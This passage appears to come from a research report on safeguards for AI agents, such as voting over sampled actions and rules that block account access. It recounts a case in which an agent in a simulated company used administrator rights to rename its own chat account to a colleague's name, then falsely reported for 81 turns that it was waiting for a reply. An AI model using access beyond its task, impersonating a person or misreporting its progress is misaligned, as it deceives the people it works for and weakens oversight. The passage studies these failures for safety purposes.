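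A step that nobody expected to be risky can also do harm. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. A vote before the change might have prevented it if most samples had chosen to search the staff directory, but a rule that blocked access to user accounts would have prevented it regardless of the vote.

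None of the 95 failed runs affected an outside system, so they provide no evidence of how well voting protects against irreversible actions. In principle, extra protection takes little computation if few actions are irreversible. If they make up 1% of a task's steps, doubling the required lead for those steps adds about 1% to the total computation. But someone has to identify those steps in advance, and if the model usually proposes the same harmful action, a larger lead makes that action more likely to win.
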